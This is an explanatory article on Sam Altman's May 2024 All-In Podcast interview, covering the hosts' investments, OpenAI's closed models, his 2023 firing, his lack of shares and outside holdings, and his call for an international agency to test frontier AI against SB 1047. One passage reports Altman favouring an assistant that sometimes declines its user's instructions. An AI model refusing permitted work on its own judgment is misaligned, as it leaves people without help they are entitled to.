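# Sam Altman's May 2024 interview on the All-In Podcast

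## What was the interview, and what was in dispute about OpenAI at the time?

On 10 May 2024 the All-In Podcast, an American show about business, technology and politics, released an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. All-In Podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman* (2024) runs for 103 minutes. Altman appears for about the first 65, and the four hosts spend the rest discussing his answers and other news of the week. The interview came out six months after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated him, and three days before the company announced its next model, GPT-4o. The hosts asked why OpenAI kept its best models closed, what had gone wrong with the board, why Altman owned no shares, and what kind of AI regulation he wanted.

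### The hosts and their interests

The podcast's hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are technology investors and friends. According to All-In Podcast's *About* page, they began the show when the pandemic stopped their weekly poker game. A person familiar with the production told The Information that they also used it to find deals and build their reputations with investors in their funds. Axios (2026) reported that by June 2026 the show had hundreds of thousands of listeners and Palihapitiya's opinions carried weight in the White House. Altman talked about regulation when the four hosts questioned him in May 2024. Sacks took a government post on the subject eight months later, serving as President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026.

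At least two of the hosts had money in the businesses they asked about. Gurman, Tan and Chapman (2024) reported in *One-time ‘SPAC king’ Chamath Palihapitiya just fired 2 partners* that Palihapitiya's firm, Social Capital, backed the AI chip company Groq in 2017 and 2018 through a $60 million convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Two months before the interview, he was urging developers to use Groq to save money, according to Benzinga's *SPAC King Chamath Palihapitiya Shares Key Insights For Success*. He raised with Altman the cost and slowness of AI models and the industry's dependence on Nvidia chips, the problems Groq offers to solve.

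Sacks runs the venture firm Craft Ventures. He was also chairman of Glue, a workplace chat application with built-in AI that opened to the public on 14 May, four days after the episode, according to Garfinkle (2024), in *David Sacks’ Slack challenger Glue has opened up to the public*. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Glue would use both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Claude 3, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and choose between them for each question. That made Sacks a customer of OpenAI who also stood to benefit from good alternatives to it. Neither Groq nor Glue comes up during Altman's interview.

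Friedberg heads a genetics company, Ohalo, and a firm that builds businesses in food, agriculture and the life sciences. He asked most of the questions about AI for science and made the longest objection to government audits of AI models. Calacanis, the moderator, is an early-stage investor. When he asked whether regulation would crush start-ups, he mentioned that the hosts invest in them.

### The recording and its terms

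Calacanis opened by saying he had known Altman for almost 20 years. The venture firm Sequoia Capital had backed their companies and put both men in its first class of "scouts", outsiders who invest small sums on the firm's behalf. Altman picked the payments company Stripe and Calacanis picked Uber. Calacanis had heard that the fund turned a few million dollars into more than 200 million. At the end, the hosts invited Altman back to their poker game, and Calacanis recounted a hand he had once played against him.

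After Altman left, Calacanis said that guests do not see questions beforehand or edit the transcript, and that "nothing is out of bounds". He then explained why the hosts had not asked about Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman in February 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its founding purpose. Calacanis said that Altman could not have commented on the case, so asking would have wasted limited time. The hosts had friends on both sides of the lawsuit, and a couple of minutes later Calacanis announced that Musk would speak at the show's annual conference for the third time.

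These terms rule out a scripted interview, but the hosts were still gentle with Altman. Sacks began by asking when GPT-5 would come out. Altman replied that OpenAI takes its time over major releases and might not use that name, and nobody asked him for a release date again.

The interview was recorded on 8 or 9 May. Altman says that OpenAI released its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, "yesterday", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s evolving Model Spec aims to guide the behavior of AI models* (2024) dates that release to 8 May. But minutes after the interview, one of the hosts says that Google announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, "today". Google also made that announcement on 8 May, so either Altman or the host was off by a day.

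Speech-recognition software produced the surviving full transcripts of the conversation, so only the recording is a reliable source for who said what. One transcript of All-In Podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman* has timestamps but doesn't identify the speakers. Another identifies them by number but gets some wrong. For example, Altman's remark that he had been "discussing ideas" for a device with the designer Jony Ive appears under Palihapitiya's number. In both transcripts, Altman rejects the idea of a "magic AGI in the sky" that invents the future and is "showing it down upon us". The word was "showering", as it appears in the excerpts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*.

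### OpenAI up to May 2024

Calacanis dated the founding of OpenAI to 2016, but the organisation announced itself on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On openness, it said only that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents it had. In the press, Higginbotham (2015) put this more firmly in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, telling readers that OpenAI would make any advances public. Much of the later complaint that OpenAI broke its word depends on which version one treats as the promise.

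The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In its charter of 2018 OpenAI gave a more commercial definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, mainly by building it first-hand. (Principles that Altman published in 2026 are more concerned with the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

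Building it turned out to cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of the board's members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Musk had left the board a year earlier.

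OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Calacanis's introduction, it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, OpenAI received $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023, and its revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, and much of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days he was chief executive again, for reasons that outsiders still did not fully understand when he gave his own account on the podcast.

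OpenAI was involved in several disputes at the time. It was a nonprofit whose founders had talked of sharing research, but it was selling access to models that nobody outside could inspect. Its board, which was supposed to put the mission before money, had tried and failed to remove Altman as chief executive. *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI over the use of its articles as training data. California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Altman had asked for regulation, but some people suspected he wanted rules only a rich company could afford to follow.

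### Open and closed models

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and lets others use it only through an app or a programming interface, and open-weight if anyone may download the weights. The speakers call open-weight models "open source", although a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data and code needed to recreate the model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and they may be closed or open-weight.

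In May 2024 OpenAI's frontier model was GPT-4, a closed model that the company had released in March 2023 and kept improving. Only paying customers had it. Altman said it made him "sad" that OpenAI had not found a way to give free users the same level of technology, which was too expensive to run for everyone. GPT-4's main open-weight challenger was Llama 3, which Meta had released in April. Sacks, an investor, told Altman that many people had concluded from Llama 3 that open models had caught up with GPT-4, though he did not think it equal "in all dimensions". Sacks was giving his impression and cited no test results, but Altman did not dispute it. If a free model could do nearly the same work, customers had less reason to pay for OpenAI's, and the argument that secrecy kept people safe was weaker.

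### How the hour was spent

| Starts at | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 2½ | Calacanis's introduction |
| 2:28 | 19½ | GPT-5, cost, open and closed models, chips, devices, assistants |
| 21:56 | 11 | AI agents and apps, science, reasoning |
| 33:01 | 9 | Copyright and music |
| 42:02 | 8 | Regulation |
| 49:55 | 2½ | Basic income and "universal basic compute" |
| 52:23 | 13 | The firing, shares, outside deals, how OpenAI works |
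| 1:05:33 | 5 | The hosts' verdict, without Altman |
| 1:10:38 | 32½ | Other news |

The hosts argued with Altman most about regulation, though it took less time than copyright. He was more relaxed about products. When Sacks asked what AI on every phone might make possible, Altman described two kinds of assistant. One is an extension of its owner, a "ghost" or "alter ego" that answers email in the owner's name without mentioning it. The other is like a senior employee. It knows its employer well and has access to the email, but it remains separate, explains what it expects to go wrong, and sometimes declines to do as it is told. Altman preferred the second. Palihapitiya pointed out that companies such as Uber and DoorDash do not want to become mere pipes behind somebody else's assistant. Altman proposed that people and AI systems use the same interfaces, so that he could watch the assistant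 click through the DoorDash app and stop it when it chose wrongly. This would let users oversee the assistant, but it does little for DoorDash because its customers would still be giving their orders to OpenAI.

Friedberg asked whether general models would put out of business the start-ups building models like AlphaFold, which are trained from scratch on specialized data for a single task. Altman thought that AI lacked reasoning "across the board", and that a model which could reason might be connected to a chemistry simulator or any other tool. He called his belief that reasoning would carry over between fields "an intuition and a hope". His one piece of evidence was an exchange with ChatGPT while he was ill. It told him it was unsure on some point, he pasted in a paper he had not read, and it changed its answer without retraining. He conceded that OpenAI's video model, Sora, did not start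 from a language model, which counted against his view. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, that September.

On copyright, Calacanis asked what was fair to artists whose work goes into a model. Altman said that OpenAI had "a very reasonable position" under current law on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. He described a spectrum from a model learning the Pythagorean theorem from the internet, which hardly anyone objects to, to a model making art in the style or likeness of a particular artist. He expected the argument to move from training data to what a model does when someone uses it. If a user asks for a song in the style of Taylor Swift, a model that was never trained on her songs might still have been trained on text about her and her themes. People would still have to decide whether the model should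 comply, whether she could opt in or out, and how she should be paid.

Friedberg objected that a model which learns song structure from recordings does what any human musician does. Altman agreed about the learning but remained concerned about prompts that name an artist. Friedberg then asked whether Altman would train a model on all the music ever recorded, pay no royalties, and forbid such prompts. Altman replied that OpenAI had decided not to make music for now, partly because it was hard to know where to draw these lines. He had asked some musicians to imagine that OpenAI paid 10,000 musicians to create a training set and used nothing else. They could find no objection in principle but still disliked the idea.

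The Swift example shows that licensing the training data would not settle every complaint. But Altman left out that rules about what a model may produce do not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to copy the songs or newspaper articles in the first place. OpenAI was facing that question in court, and Altman did not answer Friedberg's version of it.

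## How did Altman explain OpenAI's closed models, its board and his lack of shares?

Altman was again indirect when the hosts asked why OpenAI kept its models closed. He spent most of the exchange, which lasted almost nine minutes near the start of the interview, describing the product OpenAI wanted to build. Near the end of the interview, he described his firing without giving a reason for it, and said he had no shares because of a rule about OpenAI's board.

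### Staying ahead of open models

Palihapitiya began with Devin, an AI system for writing software that the start-up Cognition had demonstrated that March. He said that within weeks "some kid" had published a free version, OpenDevin, that was almost as good. He asked Altman to explain the business decision to keep OpenAI's models closed.

The example was weaker than it sounded. A group of programmers and researchers built OpenDevin, and Palihapitiya cited no test in which it came close to Devin. Both products are agents, programs that give a language model tools and let it work through a task in steps. OpenDevin's developers had published their agent's code, but users still had to connect it to a language model, which could be a closed one such as GPT-4. OpenDevin might therefore bring OpenAI new customers while taking some from Cognition.

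Altman saw "great roles for both" open and closed models. He said OpenAI had published some models and would publish more. One of those already published was Whisper, a speech-recognition model. He personally wanted an open model, as good as possible, that ran on his phone, but didn't know whether OpenAI or somebody else would make it. When a host suggested Llama 3, Altman said he hadn't tried it. He thought there might be a version with seven billion weights, though the smallest had eight billion.

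Sacks then asked how OpenAI could stay ahead of open models, now that Llama 3 was close to GPT-4. Altman replied that OpenAI was trying to make a "useful intelligence layer", of which the model was one part, rather than the "smartest set of weights" it could. It would have to keep its customers as any other business does, with a good product at a good price. He began to say that OpenAI would stay "pretty far ahead" of everyone else, then said instead that he hoped it would.

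This is a reasonable account of competition. People stay with a product because it is fast or works with their other software, and a rival who downloads Llama 3 gets neither advantage. But OpenDevin is an awkward example for Altman, because its developers had quickly copied the software around a model, which is where he expected OpenAI to find much of its value. And if the weights matter so little to the business, OpenAI should lose little by publishing them. Altman didn't mention the obvious commercial reason to hold them back, which is that rivals could sell the same model without having paid to train it.

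His answer also fits badly with the company's mission. AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, would presumably need weights close to the smartest anyone has made. Altman could reply that the charter's definition refers to "systems", and that a model with good tools may reach AGI before a smarter model without them. Still, a company with limited chips has to choose between making today's model cheaper and making the next one smarter. His remark suited GPT-4o, which ran faster than GPT-4 Turbo at half the price. It applied much less to o1, a slower and more expensive model whose selling point was better reasoning.

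One of the hosts suggested that all the well-funded models would end up about equally accurate, and that companies would then compete for private training data. Altman doubted that they would compete for data, because he thought a smart enough model shouldn't need more of it for training. But he did expect "lots of very capable models in the world". He felt as if OpenAI had stumbled on a new fact of nature that other people would figure out too. If so, secrecy can only delay the spread of powerful AI. A delay might still be worth having if governments and companies used it to prepare, but Altman didn't make that argument.

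### Free access and open weights

As Calacanis remembered it, OpenAI's founders had said that AI was too important for any one company to own, and had later decided that it was too dangerous for everybody to see. He said cynics thought the real reason for the change was money, and asked how OpenAI had come to its conclusion.

Altman said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly because "we want the world to see this". Few people thought AI was important in October 2022, he said, and the free version of ChatGPT, which carried no advertising, had given people a useful tool and got them thinking about what was coming. He admitted that OpenAI was "fumbling our way through this, like everybody else" and would probably change its strategy many more times. He recalled that the founders had wondered on their first day whether to write some papers or stand around a whiteboard.

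Calacanis had asked who could see inside the technology, and Altman answered by talking about who could use it. Use matters more to most people, because someone with no money or technical skill gets a great deal from a free chatbot and nothing from a model's weights, a huge file of numbers that needs expensive chips to run. But with a closed model, the company decides what it will refuse to do, when it will change and what it will cost, and can keep what people type into it. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and let researchers study how the model arrives at its answers. They also let a start-up build on a version that nobody can withdraw, though this means the developer can't take it away from criminals.

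OpenAI had already published a fuller answer than Altman gave. In March 2024, responding to Musk's lawsuit, it released a January 2016 email in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". The email shows that the founders had considered becoming less open long before they had anything to sell, which counts against the cynics. But Sutskever also called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, so the early openness had a practical motive too.

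Altman's description of the free product is now out of date. Within days of the interview, GPT-4o gave free users the GPT-4-level technology he had wanted them to have. In early 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in the United States, including free users. On the podcast, Altman had cited the lack of advertising as a sign that OpenAI gave ChatGPT away for the public's benefit, though he had not promised to keep it ad-free.

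Altman later moved toward open weights. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, he wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't their highest priority. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. On the podcast Altman had wished for a model that could run on a phone, and he said the smaller gpt-oss model could, although it needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model, without open weights.

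Altman has since talked more about power. When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, he published a post arguing that AI should be widely distributed, not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). In August he told the podcaster David Senra that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Free access to a closed model does little for this aim, because the developer can still change the model or shut it off, however many people use it.

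### The firing

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel room for a Formula One race when the board fired him on 17 November 2023. He got a text the night before and then joined a call with the directors. So many people tried to reach him that his phone became unusable, and he spent a few hours in an "absolute fugue state" before flying home. By that evening he had decided to do AGI research somewhere and felt "pretty happy about the future". The next morning a couple of directors rang him about coming back. The board then hired a different interim chief executive, and a few days later Altman got his job back.

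Altman described what happened to him but not why. The board had said at the time that he was not "consistently candid" with it, but nobody on the podcast quoted that statement to him. Sacks asked instead whether directors who had worked only for nonprofits had clashed with those who had worked in start-ups. Altman began to say that there had always been culture clashes, broke off, and said that not all of the directors were his favourite people. He said he strongly disagreed with their decisions but had "never once doubted their integrity" or their commitment to safe and beneficial AGI.

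Sacks's theory doesn't fit the vote, because only one of the four directors who removed Altman, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, had the sort of background Sacks described. Of the other three, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer company Quora, Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

Toner's version came out on 28 May, 18 days after the All-In episode. She had recorded it some weeks earlier, according to her post in Fortune (2024), so it wasn't a reply to Altman. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was going on and sometimes lied. She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety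 procedures. After she co-wrote a paper that he disliked, she said, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She also said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors that they couldn't trust him either, and sent screenshots as evidence.

Toner's examples differ in weight. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the board didn't hear about ChatGPT in advance, but points out that the underlying model had been available for eight months and that OpenAI's staff expected little of the launch. The highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. Toner gave no details to support her claim about safety procedures. The most serious charge concerns her board seat. *The New York Times* had reported that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner out, which McCauley called "absolutely false". Altman said that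 he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

OpenAI's new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, two months before the podcast. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers thought he had lied.

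In 2024 Toner was the only person accusing him of this under her own name. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which began in Oakland in April 2026, more people did so. The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists four witnesses who testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing.

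Altman put it all down to miscommunication and lost trust. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported him as saying that the board had told him only that he wasn't consistently candid and had refused to discuss the reasons. He also called the firing an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026), in sharp contrast to the respect he had expressed on the podcast. He said he had agreed to return only if the old board left, whereas on the podcast he had said only that he loved OpenAI and its people and agreed to come back.

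### Why he held no shares

When a host asked Altman why he had given up so much money, he said he wished he had taken shares so that he "never had to answer this question". He originally took none because the nonprofit's board needed "a majority of disinterested directors".

Disinterested here means having no financial stake. Since 2019, OpenAI had allowed only a minority of its directors to hold one. The directors might have to hold back a profitable model that seemed unsafe, and a director with shares could lose money by doing so. Altman was both a director and chief executive, and because he took no shares, he counted towards the disinterested majority.

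Altman's lack of shares mattered by November 2023 because the board had shrunk to six. Only Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had shares. If Altman had owned some too, half the board would have had a stake, and it would have lost its disinterested majority. But the rule requiring that majority didn't forbid him to own shares, and OpenAI could have given him some and kept the majority by appointing another outsider.

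That would have served the purpose of the rule better. A chief executive is not disinterested in the company he runs, because his influence and reputation depend on it and one of the board's main jobs is to decide whether he should stay. Altman has nearly conceded this. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026), a report on his interview with *Vanity Fair*, quotes him as saying it "would be closer to true" that he does the job for power than for money, though he also mentions interesting work and leaving a mark.

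One argument for the rule is that shares are easier to count than ambition. But shares didn't decide how directors voted in 2023. Sutskever voted to fire Altman even though this put the value of his own stake at some risk.

### The Startup Fund and his other investments

Toner's more specific complaint was that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests outside money in young AI companies, while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI had said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. In April it announced that he no longer owned it.

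In court Altman said that he had never received money from the fund. He had held the controlling position because he was the only senior executive without shares in OpenAI, and giving the position to any of the others would have had bad tax consequences. His lack of shares, which made him count as disinterested, was therefore also why OpenAI put the fund in his name. If he earned nothing from the fund, he may have told the truth about his finances, but the directors still needed to know about it because they couldn't judge whether he was disinterested without knowing what he owned.

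He did have a small indirect interest in OpenAI. Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, holds a stake, and he has a share in one of its funds. He didn't mention this on the podcast, or in May 2023 when he told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him in court over the Senate answer. The answer was true of shares held directly, and the indirect interest wasn't secret. A witness quoted by Rude Vulture said they had seen it on OpenAI's website for as long as they could remember.

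His investments in other companies matter far more. Calacanis mentioned the device maker Humane, the eye-scanning "orb" of Altman's identity project, the talks with Jony Ive and a reported plan to raise $7 trillion for chip factories. He asked whether the directors had stopped trusting Altman because they couldn't tell which opportunities belonged to OpenAI and which to Altman. Altman answered that any device or chip company would belong to OpenAI and was not a "Sam project". He said he didn't know where the $7 trillion figure had come from.

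He was right about those ventures. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, the device company Ive co-founded, for about $6.5 billion in shares. That October it announced it would design its own chips and develop them with Broadcom. But his answer didn't cover the companies he had already invested in, and the hosts moved on to another topic.

A court exhibit set those out two years later. At the end of 2025 Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest holdings were these:

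| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |

Some of the conflicts are minor. Molo questioned him about a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake there was worth $3.2 million, a tiny part of a fortune that Forbes puts at $4 billion. The conflict over Helion is more serious. Helion has no revenue, and according to Reuters' figures Altman owns nearly a third of it, so a large customer could greatly increase the value of his shares. He testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. When the companies signed an agreement in 2024, he recused himself on both sides, but he stayed on Helion's board until March 2026. The recusal kept him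 out of the final decision, though he had already helped bring Helion to the attention of OpenAI's directors.

Shortly after the interview, in May 2024, OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit. Altman's shares in the company had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year. Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people had been in the room and that OpenAI's board was to approve any final terms. He had sold the shares by the end of 2025.

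These holdings became part of the trial record, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether they had influenced OpenAI. The jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, CTV News reported, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. By then, ten Republican state attorneys general had asked the federal securities regulator to examine OpenAI's documents, and a House committee had asked Altman how the company prevents conflicts of interest.

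### Shares after the restructuring

In September 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7 per cent of the company as part of a restructuring. He told staff there were no plans to give him a giant stake. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and he received no shares.

The business is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI dropped the limit on investors' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft got about 27 per cent. KTVU gives the company's valuation as $852 billion, which makes the foundation's stake worth about $220 billion. Altman told the court that he could never have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through donations, which is hard to dispute. But the foundation's wealth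 now depends on the company's value, so even a director with no shares has a financial reason to hesitate before slowing the business down.

Altman is chief executive of both the foundation and the company. Molo asked him whether he could fire himself, since the foundation oversees the company's chief executive. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said that he had "no present intent of doing so".

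Altman still owns no OpenAI shares directly. In the *Vanity Fair* interview he described his Y Combinator interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" and called not taking shares a mistake, because it had destroyed trust. He had said much the same on the podcast, where he thought owning shares would have made his motives clear and saved him from "conspiracy theories". Taking shares might not have ended the suspicion, since Musk also sued Brockman, who did take shares, for enriching himself.

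## Why did Altman want an international agency for the most powerful AI, and were the hosts' objections sound?

Doubts about Altman's motives also came up throughout the discussion of regulation. When the hosts asked what "regulate AI" meant and what he thought of California's plans, Altman said he was concerned about most of the proposals he had seen and about the prospect of every state writing its own rules. He said he was most interested in having an international agency oversee the most powerful systems.

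### The proposal

Altman expected frontier AI systems to be able to cause "significant global harm" at some point in the "not super distant future", which he said did not mean decades, though he admitted he might be wrong. He wanted an international agency to oversee the most powerful systems, as the world oversees nuclear weapons, and make sure they undergo reasonable safety testing. The agency would judge a model by its outputs, as he believed regulators judge aircraft. He preferred an agency to rules written into law because he thought such rules would be wrong within 12 months, even if "true world experts" wrote them.

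Towards the end of the interview, Altman said the agency should test models capable of designing and deploying a bioweapon on their own, or of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design so that each version is better at making the next. It should test these models whether or not anybody meant to use those capabilities. He didn't think GPT-4 posed a "material threat" of this kind.

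Altman had been making the case for a year. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new American agency should license AI models above a certain capability level and be able to revoke the licences. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for international oversight. Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them.

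On the podcast, Altman asked for less. He didn't mention licences or limits on deployment, or say what would happen to a model that failed its tests.

His forecast has held up in part. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under its safeguards for "High" biological capability, the level at which a model might help a novice make a known biological threat. The company called the safeguards a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Even if it could, helping a novice would fall well short of designing and deploying a weapon by itself.

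### Regulatory capture and the $10 billion line

Calacanis put the main criticism to Altman, which was that OpenAI had the money to lobby and "cozy up" to politicians while start-ups did not. He called this regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage, and mentioned a talk that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave at the podcast's conference in September 2023. Gurley had argued that regulation tends to protect incumbents, and had warned that the large AI companies were seeking it for that reason.

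The hosts had raised the same suspicion in an episode after Altman's Senate testimony. According to Summify's summary of that episode, *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators*, they discussed whether licensing was a way to secure OpenAI's lead. They tended to think nobody could regulate open models that run on personal devices, and compared trying to do so to auditing every Linux upgrade.

Altman replied that the rule could apply only to models trained on hardware costing more than $10 billion or $100 billion, so no start-up would have to comply. He added that he was "super nervous" about regulatory overreach and had seen regulatory capture get very bad in other industries.

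These figures are much higher than the one in SB 1047, the California bill. The bill set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which was above the estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models of the time, according to Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024). By July, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to wording quoted by Orrick (2024), a law firm. That is the cost of renting computers for one training run, whereas Altman was talking about the price of the computers themselves.

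Some rough arithmetic shows the difference. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take one chip about 69 million hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. If each chip costs $40,000 to buy, including its share of the servers and networking, hardware at different prices would get through the same run as follows:

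| Price of the hardware | H100 chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion | 32,000 | 90 days |
| $10 billion | 250,000 | 12 days |
| $100 billion | 2.5 million | 28 hours |

In three months, a developer could therefore train a model covered by SB 1047 on about an eighth of the hardware that Altman's lower figure implies. Grok 3, which Musk's AI company xAI released in February 2025, would have fallen under SB 1047 but not under Altman's agency. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training it took more than 4 × 10^26 operations. xAI used a cluster of 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, which cost $4 billion to $8 billion at the same prices.

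By 2026, the lower threshold of $10 billion covers more machines. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 newer Nvidia chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which puts such a site well over $10 billion but well under $100 billion. The leading developers don't publish how much computing they use, but machines of this size can pass 10^26 operations within days, so SB 1047 would probably cover all their main models. With a $100 billion threshold, Altman's agency would probably still have nothing to test, unless it counted a developer's separate sites together.

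Altman's threshold does address the complaint about the cost of compliance. In May 2024 it would have exempted every company, including OpenAI, which had reason to expect to be among the first to cross it. Two months earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer.

But capture can happen in other ways. A later government could lower the threshold, and an agency that oversees three or four companies would have to hire and learn from them. Altman's preference for an agency over detailed law increases the risk, because companies gain more from influencing officials who have more discretion. Detailed laws go out of date, but companies have to lobby in public to change them.

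The threshold also fits badly with the dangers he named. A model's ability to help make a weapon doesn't depend on the price of the computer that trained it, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Altman also didn't say whether the price of the whole site would count if a small company rented part of a $40 billion one. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. That objection applies more strongly to a threshold of $10 billion.

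### Did SB 1047 give the government a right to audit code?

Friedberg said the California bill and some federal proposals would have the government audit a model's software and weights, including trade secrets, and that developers would "need their checkmark" before releasing it. Later he feared that restricting the technology would bring on "almost like a dark ages type of era". Both passages have the same speaker number in the All-In Podcast transcript that numbers the speakers. The other three hosts can be identified from what they say and how the others address them, which leaves Friedberg.

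Altman largely agreed with him. He said there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there", such as auditing all of a company's source code and looking at its weights "one by one". He didn't say which proposals would do this.

SB 1047 would not have. On the day the episode came out, it was waiting for a hearing before the state Senate's Appropriations Committee on 16 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The text then in force dated from 30 April. In the version of two weeks earlier, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the procedure runs as follows:

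1. Before training, the developer may decide that its model qualifies for an exemption, because it can reasonably rule out "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. If it claims no exemption, it must protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that sets out its tests.
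3. After training, the developer runs the tests itself. If the model passes, it certifies this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.
4. If the model doesn't pass, the developer may still release it with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remains.

The bill required the developer to send the state its protocol and test results, but not its code or weights. The developer could file the certificate up to 30 days after release, so it did not need the state's approval beforehand. The only audits were ones the developer arranged. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), ten days after the episode, that nobody would need a licence or permission to train or release a model. He had considered requiring a licence for release but rejected the idea.

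Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the hosts' account "flat out misinformation and scaremongering". He was right that their claim about an audit of code and weights in SB 1047 was false. Official language may have encouraged the mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the new division as "a state entity to oversee the development of these models".

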